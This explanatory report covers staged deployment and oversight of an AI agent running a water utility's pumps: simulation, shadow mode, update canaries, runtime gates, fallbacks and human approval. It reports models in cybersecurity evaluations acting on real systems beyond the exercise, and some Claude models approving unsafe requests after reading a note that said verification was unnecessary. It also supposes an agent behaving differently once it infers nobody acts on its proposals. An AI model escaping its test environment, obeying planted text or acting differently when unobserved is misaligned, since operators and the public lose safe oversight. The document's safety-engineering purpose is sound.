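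A twin is most accurate in normal operation, where the engineers have the most data. An agent that searches for cheap schedules will tend to find the places where the twin's errors make a schedule look cheaper than it is. Suppose the twin underestimates friction in an old main by 20%, and nobody has noticed because most schedules hardly use that main. The agent finds that sending water through it looks cheap, and bases the whole night's schedule on the error. Zhang and colleagues list the gap between twin and reality among their eight failure modes, and link it to agents that choose which model to consult as they go. The utility can choose the model itself, and can check the twin's predictions against days that the engineers did not use to tune it.

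In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real controllers to a simulated process. A pump's controller, for example, receives simulated pressure readings and sends its usual signals to a computer instead of a motor. This test finds faults in the interface between the agent and the equipment. Suppose the agent requests a pump speed of 45, meaning 45% of full speed, but the controller interprets the number as 45 hertz. On a pump with a full speed of 50 hertz, that is 90%. A test done entirely in simulation would probably miss this fault, because the simulator's programmers would have built it to accept percentages.

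Engineers can also unplug the network cable halfway through a command and see whether the conventional automation takes over. But the motor, the pipe and the water are still simulated, so a valve will stick only if someone has programmed it to. The test also runs only as fast as the real equipment, so 2,000 changes take ten days. CISA and its partners suggest using software copies of the controllers to speed up testing where the physical effects don't matter.

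### Checking that the test system is cut off

All of these tests assume that the agent's actions cannot reach the live network. That assumption also needs testing, as the AI company Anthropic discovered in 2026.

Anthropic gave its models cybersecurity exercises on machines that an outside partner had set up. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither of them knew. Some of the models acted on real systems outside the exercise. A review of 141,006 runs in July found three such incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company concluded that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner.

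In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that the review's first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. A test environment was therefore connected to the internet as early as January, but nobody noticed any such connection until July.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to block every outside connection except the one to the model, and to verify this before each evaluation. Before a series of runs, testers should also have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second closed environment. During the runs, monitoring software should alert a person and end any run that exceeds its limits.

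One wrong line in a settings file could let an agent under test control a utility's live equipment. Suppose an engineer copies the live configuration to build the test system and forgets to change the address of one pumping station. The agent then tries an extreme setting that would be harmless in a simulator, and it takes effect on a real pump. To prevent this, the utility could give the test system passwords that live controllers reject. Before each session, it could also have the test machine request a reading from a live controller, and proceed only if the request fails.

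### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives live data and proposes actions, which the software records but does not carry out. The existing controller or the operators keep running the network. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about agents in small and medium-sized companies, calls this the most important discipline in its deployment plan. Shadow mode reveals missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless calls for help and corrections that employees make unnoticed. Such corrections are likely at a utility. For example, an operator may know that the gauge on one tank reads high and allow for it. A simulator built from official records would not include the gauge error, but the agent's odd proposals for that tank would reveal it.

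Shadow mode doesn't show how the system responds to the agent's own actions. Suppose that at 01:00 the agent proposes running a pump hard to fill a tank that is at 60%, but the existing controller leaves the pump off. At the agent's next reading, seven minutes later, the tank is still at about 60%, and the agent bases its next proposal on that level. By 08:00 the utility has a record of nearly 60 proposals, each based on conditions that the existing controller created.

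Errors that build up stay hidden as a result. Suppose each of the agent's changes would leave the tank *d* percentage points lower than it should be. In the shadow record every proposal looks nearly right, because the existing controller keeps the level where it belongs. If the agent were in charge and did not correct itself, the errors would add up:

error in shadow mode ≈ *d*

error after *n* live changes ≈ *n* × *d*

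An error of one point per change would leave the tank 30 points too low after 30 changes, or about three and a half hours.

Engineers can fill part of this gap with the digital twin. They start it from the live state at 01:00, let the agent run the simulated network for a day and compare the result with what happened on the real one. The twin's own errors affect the result again, but the engineers can see where a whole day of the agent's decisions leads.

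In a shadow trial, an agent that keeps a record of its proposals could notice that a tank never fills and infer that nobody is carrying them out. It might then behave differently. But the trial harms nobody, so the utility can run it through a summer and a winter. The 90-day plan in *The Integrator Advantage* may suit an agent that handles invoices, but a 90-day trial starting in February would end before the first hot weather.

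### Four stages on the live network

When the agent starts to advise, its decisions reach the pumps for the first time, through an operator who can refuse them. The utility learns whether the advice makes sense to people who know the network and why they reject some of it, but not what the rejected advice would have done. If operators carry out 150 of the day's 200 suggestions and all goes well, the other 50 remain untested, and they are probably the worst ones. Engineers can at least run those 50 through the twin before crediting the agent with a clean record. For agents at this level, Zhang and colleagues ask for evidence that explains both the accepted and the rejected advice. CISA and its partners suggest putting such recommendations through the site's existing change management process.

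Action after approval gives the agent permission to operate equipment such as pumps, though a person still approves every action. The utility can find out whether the agent carries out what it proposed, sends commands in the right order and reacts when a valve fails to move. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that the program around the model, not the model itself, require human confirmation for consequential or irreversible actions on laboratory instruments, and that each command be logged with its result and any operator override. This stage cannot show how the agent performs when nobody checks it, and a long run of approvals is weaker evidence if operators have got used to clicking "yes".

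Bounded independent action is the first stage in which the agent deals with the results of its own successive decisions without a human in between. The water agent might run one pumping station at night, within 5% of the usual speeds. Errors can now accumulate, and the agent can conflict with other equipment, such as a controller that speeds up its pump whenever the agent slows another.

A small-scale trial can be misleading because conventional controllers at the other stations make up for the agent's mistakes without anyone noticing. That compensation is lost once the agent runs every station. This is a reason to add stations one at a time and to monitor how much the remaining conventional controllers have to compensate.

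A good record at one station is also weak evidence that an agent should have wider authority if it comes mostly from ordinary days. Zhang and colleagues would therefore count evidence from rare conditions instead of hours of uneventful running, and would recheck the agent whenever its memory or tools changed. At the highest levels of autonomy, they would also require regular drills in which staff take over with the agent switched off. Their framework is untried, and they note that the few existing prototypes in energy run only on simulators.

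Returning an agent to an earlier stage should be easier than advancing it to the next one. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which a site returns to its conventional systems, and operators should be able to act on them without holding a meeting. How far back the agent goes depends on the fault. For example, if it let pressure drop on a hot evening, engineers should try to reproduce the drop in the twin. If they succeed, they can fix the agent there and repeat the later stages. Otherwise, the twin is missing something, and its earlier results are in doubt until the engineers find out what.

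### Sample criteria for the water agent

The table shows the water agent at each of the eight stages. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real utility would set its own based on the harm each kind of failure could cause.

| Stage | Evidence for moving on | Reason to stop or step back |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 300,000 changes, a tenth of them in extreme heat or frost, without a tank running dry | Any command outside a pump's rated range |
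| Digital twin | Pressure within bounds at every moment of 200 simulated emergencies | Twin and real network differ by more than 5% in pressure |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | 2,000 commands reach the right device in the right units, and the fallback takes over after each of 100 cut connections | Any command that a controller misreads |
| Shadow mode | 12 months in which engineers find no harmful proposal | A harmful proposal, or missing data in more than 1% of decisions |
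| Advice | 3 months in which operators accept at least 95% of suggestions and give a reason for each refusal | An accepted suggestion that takes pressure below its limit |
| Action after approval | 3 months and about 18,000 commands, each identical to the one the operator approved | Any command without approval |
| Bounded independent action | 12 months at one station with no breach of pressure or tank limits | Any breach, or more than two interventions by operators in a month |
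| Wider authority | One more station every three months, after a takeover drill | A breach at any station returns all of them to conventional control |

The period from the start of shadow mode to the end of the year at one station lasts at least 30 months. Most of that time is needed because the agent has to run through a summer and a winter twice, first in shadow mode and then at the station, where its actions have consequences. The year in shadow mode yields only 73,000 proposals, so most of the evidence about rare failures still has to come from the simulators.

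### Moving an update through the stages

The AI company will probably replace the underlying model several times in 30 months. Sending the agent back to the first stage after every update might mean it never finishes the sequence, but letting every new version keep the old one's authority would defeat the purpose of the stages.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes something in between. Lonkar, an independent researcher, designed the scheme for agents that rewrite their own prompts and memories, but a team could use it for changes that people make too. An update goes through four states:

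1. Candidate: the team freezes the proposed change.
2. Audit-passed: the frozen version has met the statistical tests and the mandatory checks.
3. Canary: the new version runs with limits on its workload, permissions or scope.
4. Committed: the new version has met the canary's criteria and replaces the old one.

The audit uses test cases that played no part in building the update. The update must improve at least one chosen objective by a margin the team set in advance, and it must not lose more than a set margin on anything the team has chosen to protect. It must also pass certain checks, such as those on permissions, however well it scores elsewhere. A new prompt for the water agent might have to save at least 2% on electricity while keeping pressure within bounds almost exactly as often as before.

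The candidate must not change during the canary, or it will no longer be the agent that passed the audit. Suppose the water agent has a memory and, at the end of day three of a 30-day trial, saves a note that operators never object when tank 2 falls to 35%. From then on it lets the tank run lower. The trial therefore produces three days of evidence about the audited agent and 27 about a different one. To prevent this, the utility would have to switch off lasting memory and keep the model, tools and data feeds fixed. If the agent has to adapt during the trial, Lonkar would generally treat each resulting version as a new candidate.

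This rules out agents that keep learning during operation, which other designers want. The agent in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* keeps refining its skills from live data and can develop new ones, so it might never stay the same long enough to complete a trial. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* is closer to Lonkar's view and recommends reviewed, numbered releases, partly so that memories an agent generates cannot silently change its behaviour.

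Lonkar also wants the canary to have stop conditions and someone with explicit authority to stop it. For agents that change records or trigger other processes, Lonkar suggests that shadow mode or approval may be more suitable than a live canary. After an update, the water agent would then return to shadow mode and approval for a while before it could act alone.

Small losses can also pile up over a year of monthly updates, even if every version passes its audit. Lonkar's remedy is to compare protected abilities with a fixed reference version. When the team does replace the reference, it tests the new one against the old and adds up the allowances:

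total permitted loss = current allowance + allowances at each change of reference

The evidence for the scheme comes from a statistical simulation that involved no real agent. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, each equally likely to be good (a true effect of +0.25) or harmful (−0.10). When the grader overrated every update by 0.25, an audit that relied on the grader's scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series. The other three probably contained no harmful updates, since ten good ones in a row come up about once in 1,000 series. An audit that first measured the grader's bias on a separate sample accepted no harmful updates. It also rejected about a third of the good updates with samples of 5,000, but none with samples of 20,000. The result is a warning to anyone who uses a language model to grade an agent's work, but it can't show that the scheme would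 make a real agent safer.

### How Google's cooling system went from advice to control

Google moved from AI advice to direct AI control of data-centre cooling years before today's language-model agents. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators applied them by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 a new system was applying the settings itself in several data centres.

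Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use. It then chose the most efficient settings within its safety limits. That is 288 rounds of decisions a day, not far from the water agent's 200 changes. The idea for direct control came from feedback from the operators, who had learned some useful practices from the recommendations but found carrying them out too much work.

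Google kept the new system within a narrower operating range and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. A local controller at each site checked every instruction against its own limits, and operators could return to conventional rules at any time. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the limits as the technology matured.

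The case shows that an automated system can save a lot of energy even within tight limits. It also departs from Lonkar's rule about frozen candidates, because the system improved as its training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. This was presumably tolerable because the local limits and the conventional rules stayed the same.

The case is limited evidence for a water utility. Gamble and Gao, writing for DeepMind, give no error rates and describe no test that the system had to pass before it took control. Google also owned the building, the software and the servers, so it had a say in the risk and would itself have suffered much of the damage from a cooling fault, whereas a water utility's customers have no such say.

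In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and Google reported smaller savings from later trials of a similar approach, about 9% and 13% of energy at two commercial sites. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still credits the original work with a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% improvement in power usage effectiveness, which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. The 15% figure can't be right as stated, because Google's ratio was already about 1.1 and a 15% cut would take it below 1, which is impossible. The figure probably refers to the part of the ratio above 1.

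### Low-risk tasks and widening authority

In May 2026, six of the nine agencies behind the December guidance addressed AI agents specifically in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). They write in the introduction that organisations should use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Later, they recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation gives an agent more access and autonomy step by step and takes some back after failures. It is not obvious what the added access and autonomy would be for if agents may do only low-risk work.

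The two pieces of advice are consistent if the risk of a task is separate from how freely the agent does it. For example, an agent that drafts maintenance schedules can go from drafting under review to drafting alone while the task stays low-risk. The agencies seem to make this distinction when they ask for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. But they also advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to put safety before efficiency until standards and evaluation methods mature. This suggests that the limit on task risk will eventually rise, though the agencies don't explain what would count as mature.

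*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages in which people supervise an agent less as it demonstrates that it is reliable. Its example, which was not tested, is an agent that answers customers' emails. The approach is reasonable within one kind of task but much weaker across kinds, because scheduling pumps well on a thousand uneventful nights is little evidence of how an agent would handle a burst main. *The Integrator Advantage* lists safety control among the uses to avoid altogether, along with autonomous payments and decisions to dismiss staff.

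A utility that never widened an agent's authority would learn nothing about how the agent copes with the results of its own actions, and might one day, under pressure to save money, give it full control in a single jump. If the utility widens authority gradually, each step adds only a little, so the agent could end up making 200 unsupervised changes a day without anyone having decided that this was acceptable. The utility can avoid this by setting the highest permitted stage for each kind of action before the first trial begins.

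For many actions, that stage need not be the last one. Zhang and colleagues choose the final stage for each action based on how much information the decision combines, how hard an error is to undo and how long people have to react. They would leave outage scheduling at the advice stage, where people have hours or days to decide. CAISO's assistant has stayed at that stage and is still useful. They would keep agents out of the fastest protective controls entirely.

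By these criteria, the water agent might eventually set pump speeds on its own at night, when the tanks give operators hours to respond. It would need approval to move a main valve and would never control the chlorine. A strict reading of the May guidance would probably rule out even the pumps, because a city depends on them. The utility could best reply that changing a pump's speed by 5% is low-risk whatever the pump supplies, but this is true only if the agent is unable to change it by much more, such as 50%.

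## Safety limits enforced outside the agent

An engineer could write "never change a pump's speed by more than 5%" in the water agent's prompt, and the agent would probably comply nearly every time. The engineer could also set the pump's controller to refuse larger changes. The controller's limit would still hold if the agent misread a number, followed a forged maintenance note or was switched to a new model.

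External limits are attractive because proving an agent reliable is so hard. They also suit frequent releases, since a utility can test a limit once and rely on it through many versions of the agent. How well the limits work depends on which dangers they cover and whether they fail when the agent does.

### From passwords to float switches

Permission limits restrict which commands an agent can send, and to which equipment. They can work very reliably. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) connected a language model to analysis tools for the Greek transmission grid through a layer of ordinary software. This layer enforced a list of permitted tools, a maximum number of steps and an operator's approval for any action with side effects. The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four models, including runs with hostile inputs.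 Without the layer, the one model tested went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it.

A permitted command can still be wrong at that moment, and even a simple limit needs careful wording. If the controller limits each change to 5% of the pump's current speed, the water agent could make nine increases in about an hour and raise the speed by 55% (1.05⁹ ≈ 1.55). The engineer should measure the 5% from a fixed baseline instead.

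Industrial plants have relied for decades on protection that takes the state of the equipment into account. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes interlocks from trips. An interlock prevents an action that could start an accident, such as a lift moving while its doors are open. A trip brings a process back or shuts it down when it is already leaving its safe range.

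A safety instrumented system carries out trips automatically. It consists of sensors, a logic solver that determines when to act, and final elements such as valves, according to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*. Engineers keep it separate from the normal controls so that one fault does not disable both. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) extends this separation to hardware, software, networks and staff, with a different team responsible for each system.

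A runtime gate is a separate check that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes. The last safeguard is the fallback, the conventional automation or manual operation that takes over when the agent stops.

| Protection | What it does | Example at the water utility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | Restricts which commands the agent can send | The agent's password works for pumps but not for main valves | A permitted command can still be harmful |
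| Interlock | Makes an action impossible under a set condition | A float switch keeps the filling pump off while the tank is full | It covers only the hazard it was built for |
| Safety instrumented system | Detects danger and brings the process to a safe state | A separate sensor shuts the dosing line when there is too much chlorine | It acts late, when the process is close to causing harm |
| Runtime gate | Checks the likely effect of each proposed action | A network model rejects a setting that would leave a hilltop district without pressure | Its model or data may be wrong |
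| Fallback | Runs the process without the agent | Simple controllers start a pump when the tank is low and stop it when the tank is full | It may not work when the utility needs it |

An agent should not rely on these protections every day. HSE advises engineers to treat failures of an ordinary control system as a cause of accidents, and to design its protection for the number of emergencies those failures create. Suppose a safety system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the old controller needs it once every five years. That allows an accident about once in 5,000 years. If a new agent needs it every week, the same safety system allows an accident about once in 19 years. A utility should therefore count how often its protections act, and treat a rise as a fault in the agent even if no harm has followed.

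### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, is the best-known way to combine a complex controller with a simple fallback. It originally addressed a release problem, and Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, present it as a way to change a control system's software safely while the system is running.

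One of its developers, Sha (2008), explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs that sort lists. One is fast but nobody can verify it, and the other is slow but engineers have proved it correct. The fast program runs first, and a small checker tests whether the list is in order and whether the program has added, lost or altered any items. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is, because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

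Control of physical equipment is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. In Sha's solution, the system rejects any command that might leave the simple controller unable to control the equipment. The Boeing 777 uses a similar principle. It has a complex normal flight controller and a second one based on the 747's older, simpler control laws, and the aircraft should stay within the range that the second controller can handle.

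*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable. This example comes from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 tutorial on such designs by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues. The simple controller has to take over while the state is still recoverable, with some margin for the time between checks.

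For a water tank, the level at which to switch is roughly:

switching level = lowest safe level + largest outflow × (time for the fallback to take effect + time between checks)

Suppose the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres, of which the city must keep 200 for fighting fires, and demand can reach 400 cubic metres an hour. The monitor checks the level every seven minutes. If the agent has stopped every pump, the conventional controller needs 30 minutes to restart enough of them. The level could fall for 37 minutes in total, so the switching level is 200 + 400 × 37/60, or about 447 cubic metres. The conventional controller must take over when the tank is still about 45% full, although the city's limit is 20%.

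That margin costs money, because the agent saves on electricity by letting the tank run down while power is expensive. If the pumps could restart in five minutes, the switching level would fall to 280 cubic metres. A utility might therefore gain more from its agent by buying pumps that restart faster than by buying a more capable model.

Simplex supports part of the case for rapid release. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the main controller. But they write that the mechanism should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it, and they advise against the arrangement when a simple controller would meet the requirements. A water utility should take that advice seriously because its conventional controller already keeps the city supplied. The agent has to save enough to justify the extra equipment and the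 new ways to fail.

The simple part also has to keep working when the complex part fails. Sha requires that the simple part always run on time and that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one computer, a crash stops both. The water utility's fallback should run on equipment at each pumping station and work without an internet connection, and the agent should not have permission to edit the fallback's settings.

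### A gate for grid commands

Simplex monitors the system's state and switches controllers. A runtime gate can also check each command before it takes effect, so safety does not depend on someone noticing the harm in time. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, August 2026) presents a design for power grids.

Suppose a language-model agent reads a work order that recommends switching off a heavily loaded power line. In TwinGridShield, the agent has no password for the equipment, so it can only submit a request. The request must be one of four commands: change a generator's output, switch off a line, disconnect some customers, or do nothing. It must also name real equipment and use numbers in the permitted range.

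The gate then applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates where the power would flow. The calculation is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same answer. The gate compares the result with explicit limits. The grid must stay in one piece, no line or generator may exceed its rating, and the number of disconnected customers must stay within a set allowance, with a separate allowance for critical ones. If any check fails, the gate sends nothing to the grid, lists the limits the command would have broken, and passes the matter to an operator or a separately certified controller. It also keeps a tamper-evident log.

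Rafy tested the TwinGridShield gate on a standard model grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. A random program, rather than a language model, chose the commands. Each command had an 84% chance of being unsafe in the 500 trials that represented an attack and a 6% chance in the 500 ordinary trials. The attack trials produced 421 unsafe commands. A format check alone let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious wording let through 210, and TwinGridShield let through none. It also blocked none of the safe commands in the ordinary trials, and it typically took less than a thousandth of a second.

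These results are less impressive than they look, as Rafy acknowledges. The same grid model determined both which commands counted as unsafe and which ones the gate blocked, so the perfect score and the absence of wrongly blocked commands show only that the program follows its own rules.

In a further, more informative test, Rafy changed the simulated grid but not the gate's model, so the two no longer matched. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the gate then released.

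| Error in the gate's information | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand readings too high or too low by up to this much | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Lines able to carry this much less than the model assumes | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

The gate still blocked no safe commands, but it had no safety margin. Rafy notes that a margin would catch more unsafe commands but also block some safe ones. This test did not measure how many safe commands a margin would block, which is important for an operator to know.

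The calculation also leaves out voltage, so it would not have detected the voltage rise that brought down the Spanish grid in 2025. The test covered only one command at a time. A water gate built this way might approve 30 small changes in a row that are harmless individually but together drain a tank. Combining the gate with a Simplex-style switching level would address this, because the switching level depends only on how much water remains.

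### When the gate and the agent make the same mistake

Suppose one in 1,000 of the water agent's proposals is unsafe, and the gate misses one in 1,000 of those. Then one change in a million would be harmful. At 73,000 changes a year, that is about one every 14 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the gate is no more likely to fail when the agent does. Now suppose a tenth of the unsafe proposals come from bad data that misleads both. A gauge has frozen at 70%, the agent keeps draining the tank, and the gate reads the same gauge and approves. If *u* is the share of proposals that are unsafe, *s* the share of those with a cause that also defeats the gate, and *m* the gate's miss rate for the rest, then:

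harmful changes = *u* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*)

With the figures above, this is 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about one in 10,000. The utility would have seven harmful changes a year instead of one every 14 years. Nearly all of them would come from the bad data, so making the gate a thousand times more accurate on the other unsafe proposals would hardly change the total, and the utility would do better to spend the money on a second gauge.

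*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) found the same effect in a simulated local grid with many solar panels, whose owners ask to export more power. Exporting too much pushes the voltage above its limit. An ordinary gate, which used the same information as the agent, approved 3% of unsafe requests when that information was accurate and 95% when it was corrupted.

Xia then designed a gate that also read separate electricity meters near the panels and, where there was room, tried part of the change before approving the rest. Under the same corruption, it approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, though this rose to 20% when the corruption was tailored to the gate. It also rejected 22% of safe requests when nothing was wrong. All the safe requests in the test were within 1% of the voltage limit, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. If one in 20 of the water agent's changes came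 that close to a limit, and a gate rejected 22% of the safe ones, it would wrongly block about two changes a day.

Widening the ordinary gate's safety margin was a poor substitute. At a 1% margin, the gate rejected every safe request and still approved 22% of the unsafe ones.

The share of unsafe requests approved also depended on how the gate used its extra evidence. Xia's gate approved 32% of them when it blended the meter readings into the existing estimate of the grid's state, but only 8% when the readings could overrule the estimate. Both versions were set to reject about the same share of safe requests. The water utility's frozen gauge illustrates the difference. If the gauge shows 70% and a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank indicates 20%, the average is 45%, so a gate that applies a lower limit of 40% to the average will let the agent continue. A gate that requires both readings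 to be above 40% will stop it.

Separate instruments are not enough if they depend on shared records. When Xia's records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, even the improved gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because the phase of each meter came from the same records. In a water network, the agent and the gate might share a map that shows a closed valve as open. Using a second AI model as the gate would not solve this problem, and the two models might share other faults.

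A good agent may not need a compulsory gate. In Xia's tests, three Claude models usually compared the estimate with the meters without being told to, but a note claiming that verification was unnecessary led two of the three to approve unsafe requests. When Xia later offered two of the models the gate as an optional tool, they used it in 93% to 100% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce the number of violations. Almost all the remaining violations were caused by errors in the gate itself.

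Careful agents are worth having, but safety limits still need to be enforced. A simple program that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory. A utility that updates its agent every month cannot be sure that the next version will be as careful as the last.

### What the limits leave out

A gate checks only the limits that someone has thought to include. Suppose the water utility's gate covers pressure, tank levels and pump speeds. The agent finds a low-cost schedule that stays within all of these limits but reverses the flow in an old main every night. The reversals stir up sediment, and customers get brown water. Operators had always avoided reversing the flow there, so nobody had written a limit for it. An agent that searches for savings is more likely than a person to find such gaps, because keeping within the listed limits often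 pushes its search towards dangers that nobody has listed.

Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that writing precise requirements is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. The utility can reduce the problem by asking its operators what they avoid and why, and by recording every proposal in shadow mode that the gate allowed but the operators would have refused. It can also keep the agent close to settings that people have used before, which gives up some savings but protects against dangers that nobody has listed.

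### When stopping is dangerous

Many machines can be made safe by switching them off, but a water network cannot. If all the pumps stop, the high districts lose pressure, firefighters lose their supply and dirty groundwater can seep into leaking pipes. If the pumps stay at their last settings, a tank may overflow. HSE makes the same distinction for industrial plants, where some protective actions only cut the power but others, such as emergency cooling, have to continue as long as the danger lasts. Those continuing actions depend on electricity, water or compressed air, which may fail in the same emergency.

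The fallback therefore has to keep the network running. CISA and its partners ask operators to add an AI system's new ways of failing to their existing safety and emergency procedures. For the water utility, this means deciding in advance what each pump and valve should do if the agent stops partway through a task. If the agent has opened one valve and the gate blocks its command to close another, having both open may be worse than either the original or the intended arrangement. The gate should check such commands together, and the utility should specify how to finish or undo a sequence that stops halfway.

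Unnecessary interventions do harm too. F-16 fighters have a system that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, the aircraft went into a dive, and the system saved the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers put "do no harm" first among its requirements and "do not interfere" second, ahead of preventing collisions. For example, it must not act during landing or refuelling in the air. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Operators who see a gate block good pumping schedules every night may well switch it off too. HSE asks for rules on who may override a protection, and for each override to be recorded and reviewed, which would at least show when a gate has been disabled.

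Control can also pass back and forth between the agent and the fallback. If the agent regains the pumps as soon as the tank rises above the switching level, it may drain the tank again, and the pumps will start and stop all night. Engineers can latch the fallback so that it keeps control until a person has found out what went wrong. HSE advises that trips should not reset themselves without a good reason. With a latch, one false alarm could cost the utility a night's savings, which is a fairly small loss.

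### A fallback that nobody uses

The better the agent works, the less often the utility needs its fallback, so faults in the unused equipment stay hidden. A standby pump may have seized, or the conventional controller may still have settings from before the city built 2,000 new homes. Operators also lose practice at running the network by hand.

HSE stresses that the chance of a protection failing when needed depends critically on how often staff test it. If hidden faults are rare and equally likely to appear at any time between tests, each one stays in place for half the interval on average, so:

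chance that the fallback is broken when needed ≈ time between tests ÷ (2 × average time between hidden faults)

Suppose the water utility's fallback develops a hidden fault about once in ten years. If the utility tests the fallback every year, there is a 5% chance that it will be broken when the agent fails. Monthly tests reduce that chance to about 0.4%. HSE's rule of thumb is to test at least ten times as often as either faults or emergencies occur.

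A test of the fallback has to resemble the emergency. Starting the standby pump for a minute shows that the motor turns, but not that the conventional controller can take over a half-empty tank on a hot evening. The utility could run the whole city on the fallback for one day a month, including some days of high demand, though its electricity bill would be a little higher on those days. If the utility finds it too risky to switch the agent off even on a day it chooses, it has no reliable fallback and should not be running the agent.

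## Human approval, monitoring and takeover

A utility can't write a limit for every danger, so it may also want people to oversee the agent. An experienced operator might refuse a schedule that reverses the flow in an old main, even though every pressure and tank level in it is acceptable. The operator can only catch such a problem if they have enough time to review the schedule and are still paying attention.

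### Three kinds of oversight

People can approve each action before it happens, monitor the agent with the power to stop it, or review its actions afterwards.

| Oversight | Time | Information | Authority | Skill | Suitable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The action can wait for an answer | The proposed change, the state of the network and the likely effect | To refuse or alter the proposal | Judging a plan before its results are visible | Moving a main valve |
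| Monitoring | People can notice, decide and recover before serious harm | Live readings and alarms that don't depend on the agent | To stop the agent without asking a manager | Running the network by hand | Changing pump speeds while the tanks are well filled |
| Review afterwards | Any harm stays small until the review | A full log of actions and readings | To cut the agent's permissions or withdraw it | Tracing a result back to its cause | Small speed changes that a later command can correct |

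CISA and its partners want human decision points in operational technology because operators know the context and can catch an AI system's errors, and because making decisions keeps them in practice for emergencies. They also urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where AI is changing the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to trigger human involvement. For example, the water agent might have to stop and ask an operator whenever two gauges on the same tank disagree.

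### Two hundred approvals a day

If a person had to approve all of the water agent's 200 daily changes, a request would arrive every 7.2 minutes around the clock. At 33 seconds each, the approvals would take about 110 minutes a day, and at three minutes each they would take ten hours. A utility with three shifts could find that time, but the requests would keep interrupting its operators' other work.

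The operator's attention is the bigger problem. An operator receives about 67 approval requests in an eight-hour shift. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, an operator who works five shifts a week will see a harmful one about every three weeks, among about a thousand harmless ones.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an AI agent doing office work. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of these unsafe requests. Those who saw the instructions, the agent's earlier steps and a sentence on the combined effect took a median of 33 seconds and approved 24%. They also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%.

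Most of the improvement came from the extra information. Unsafe approvals fell to 32.5% with a plain log of the same facts, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The percentages won't apply to real control rooms, because the volunteers were not trained operators and half the requests they saw were unsafe, which no control room faces.

Dangerous requests were much rarer in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a number the utility's operator would reach six hours into a shift.

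Approval prompts that arrive every seven minutes may dull attention less than a rapid stream of them, and the testers had no real project to protect. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to replace manual approval with automatic checks for most users.

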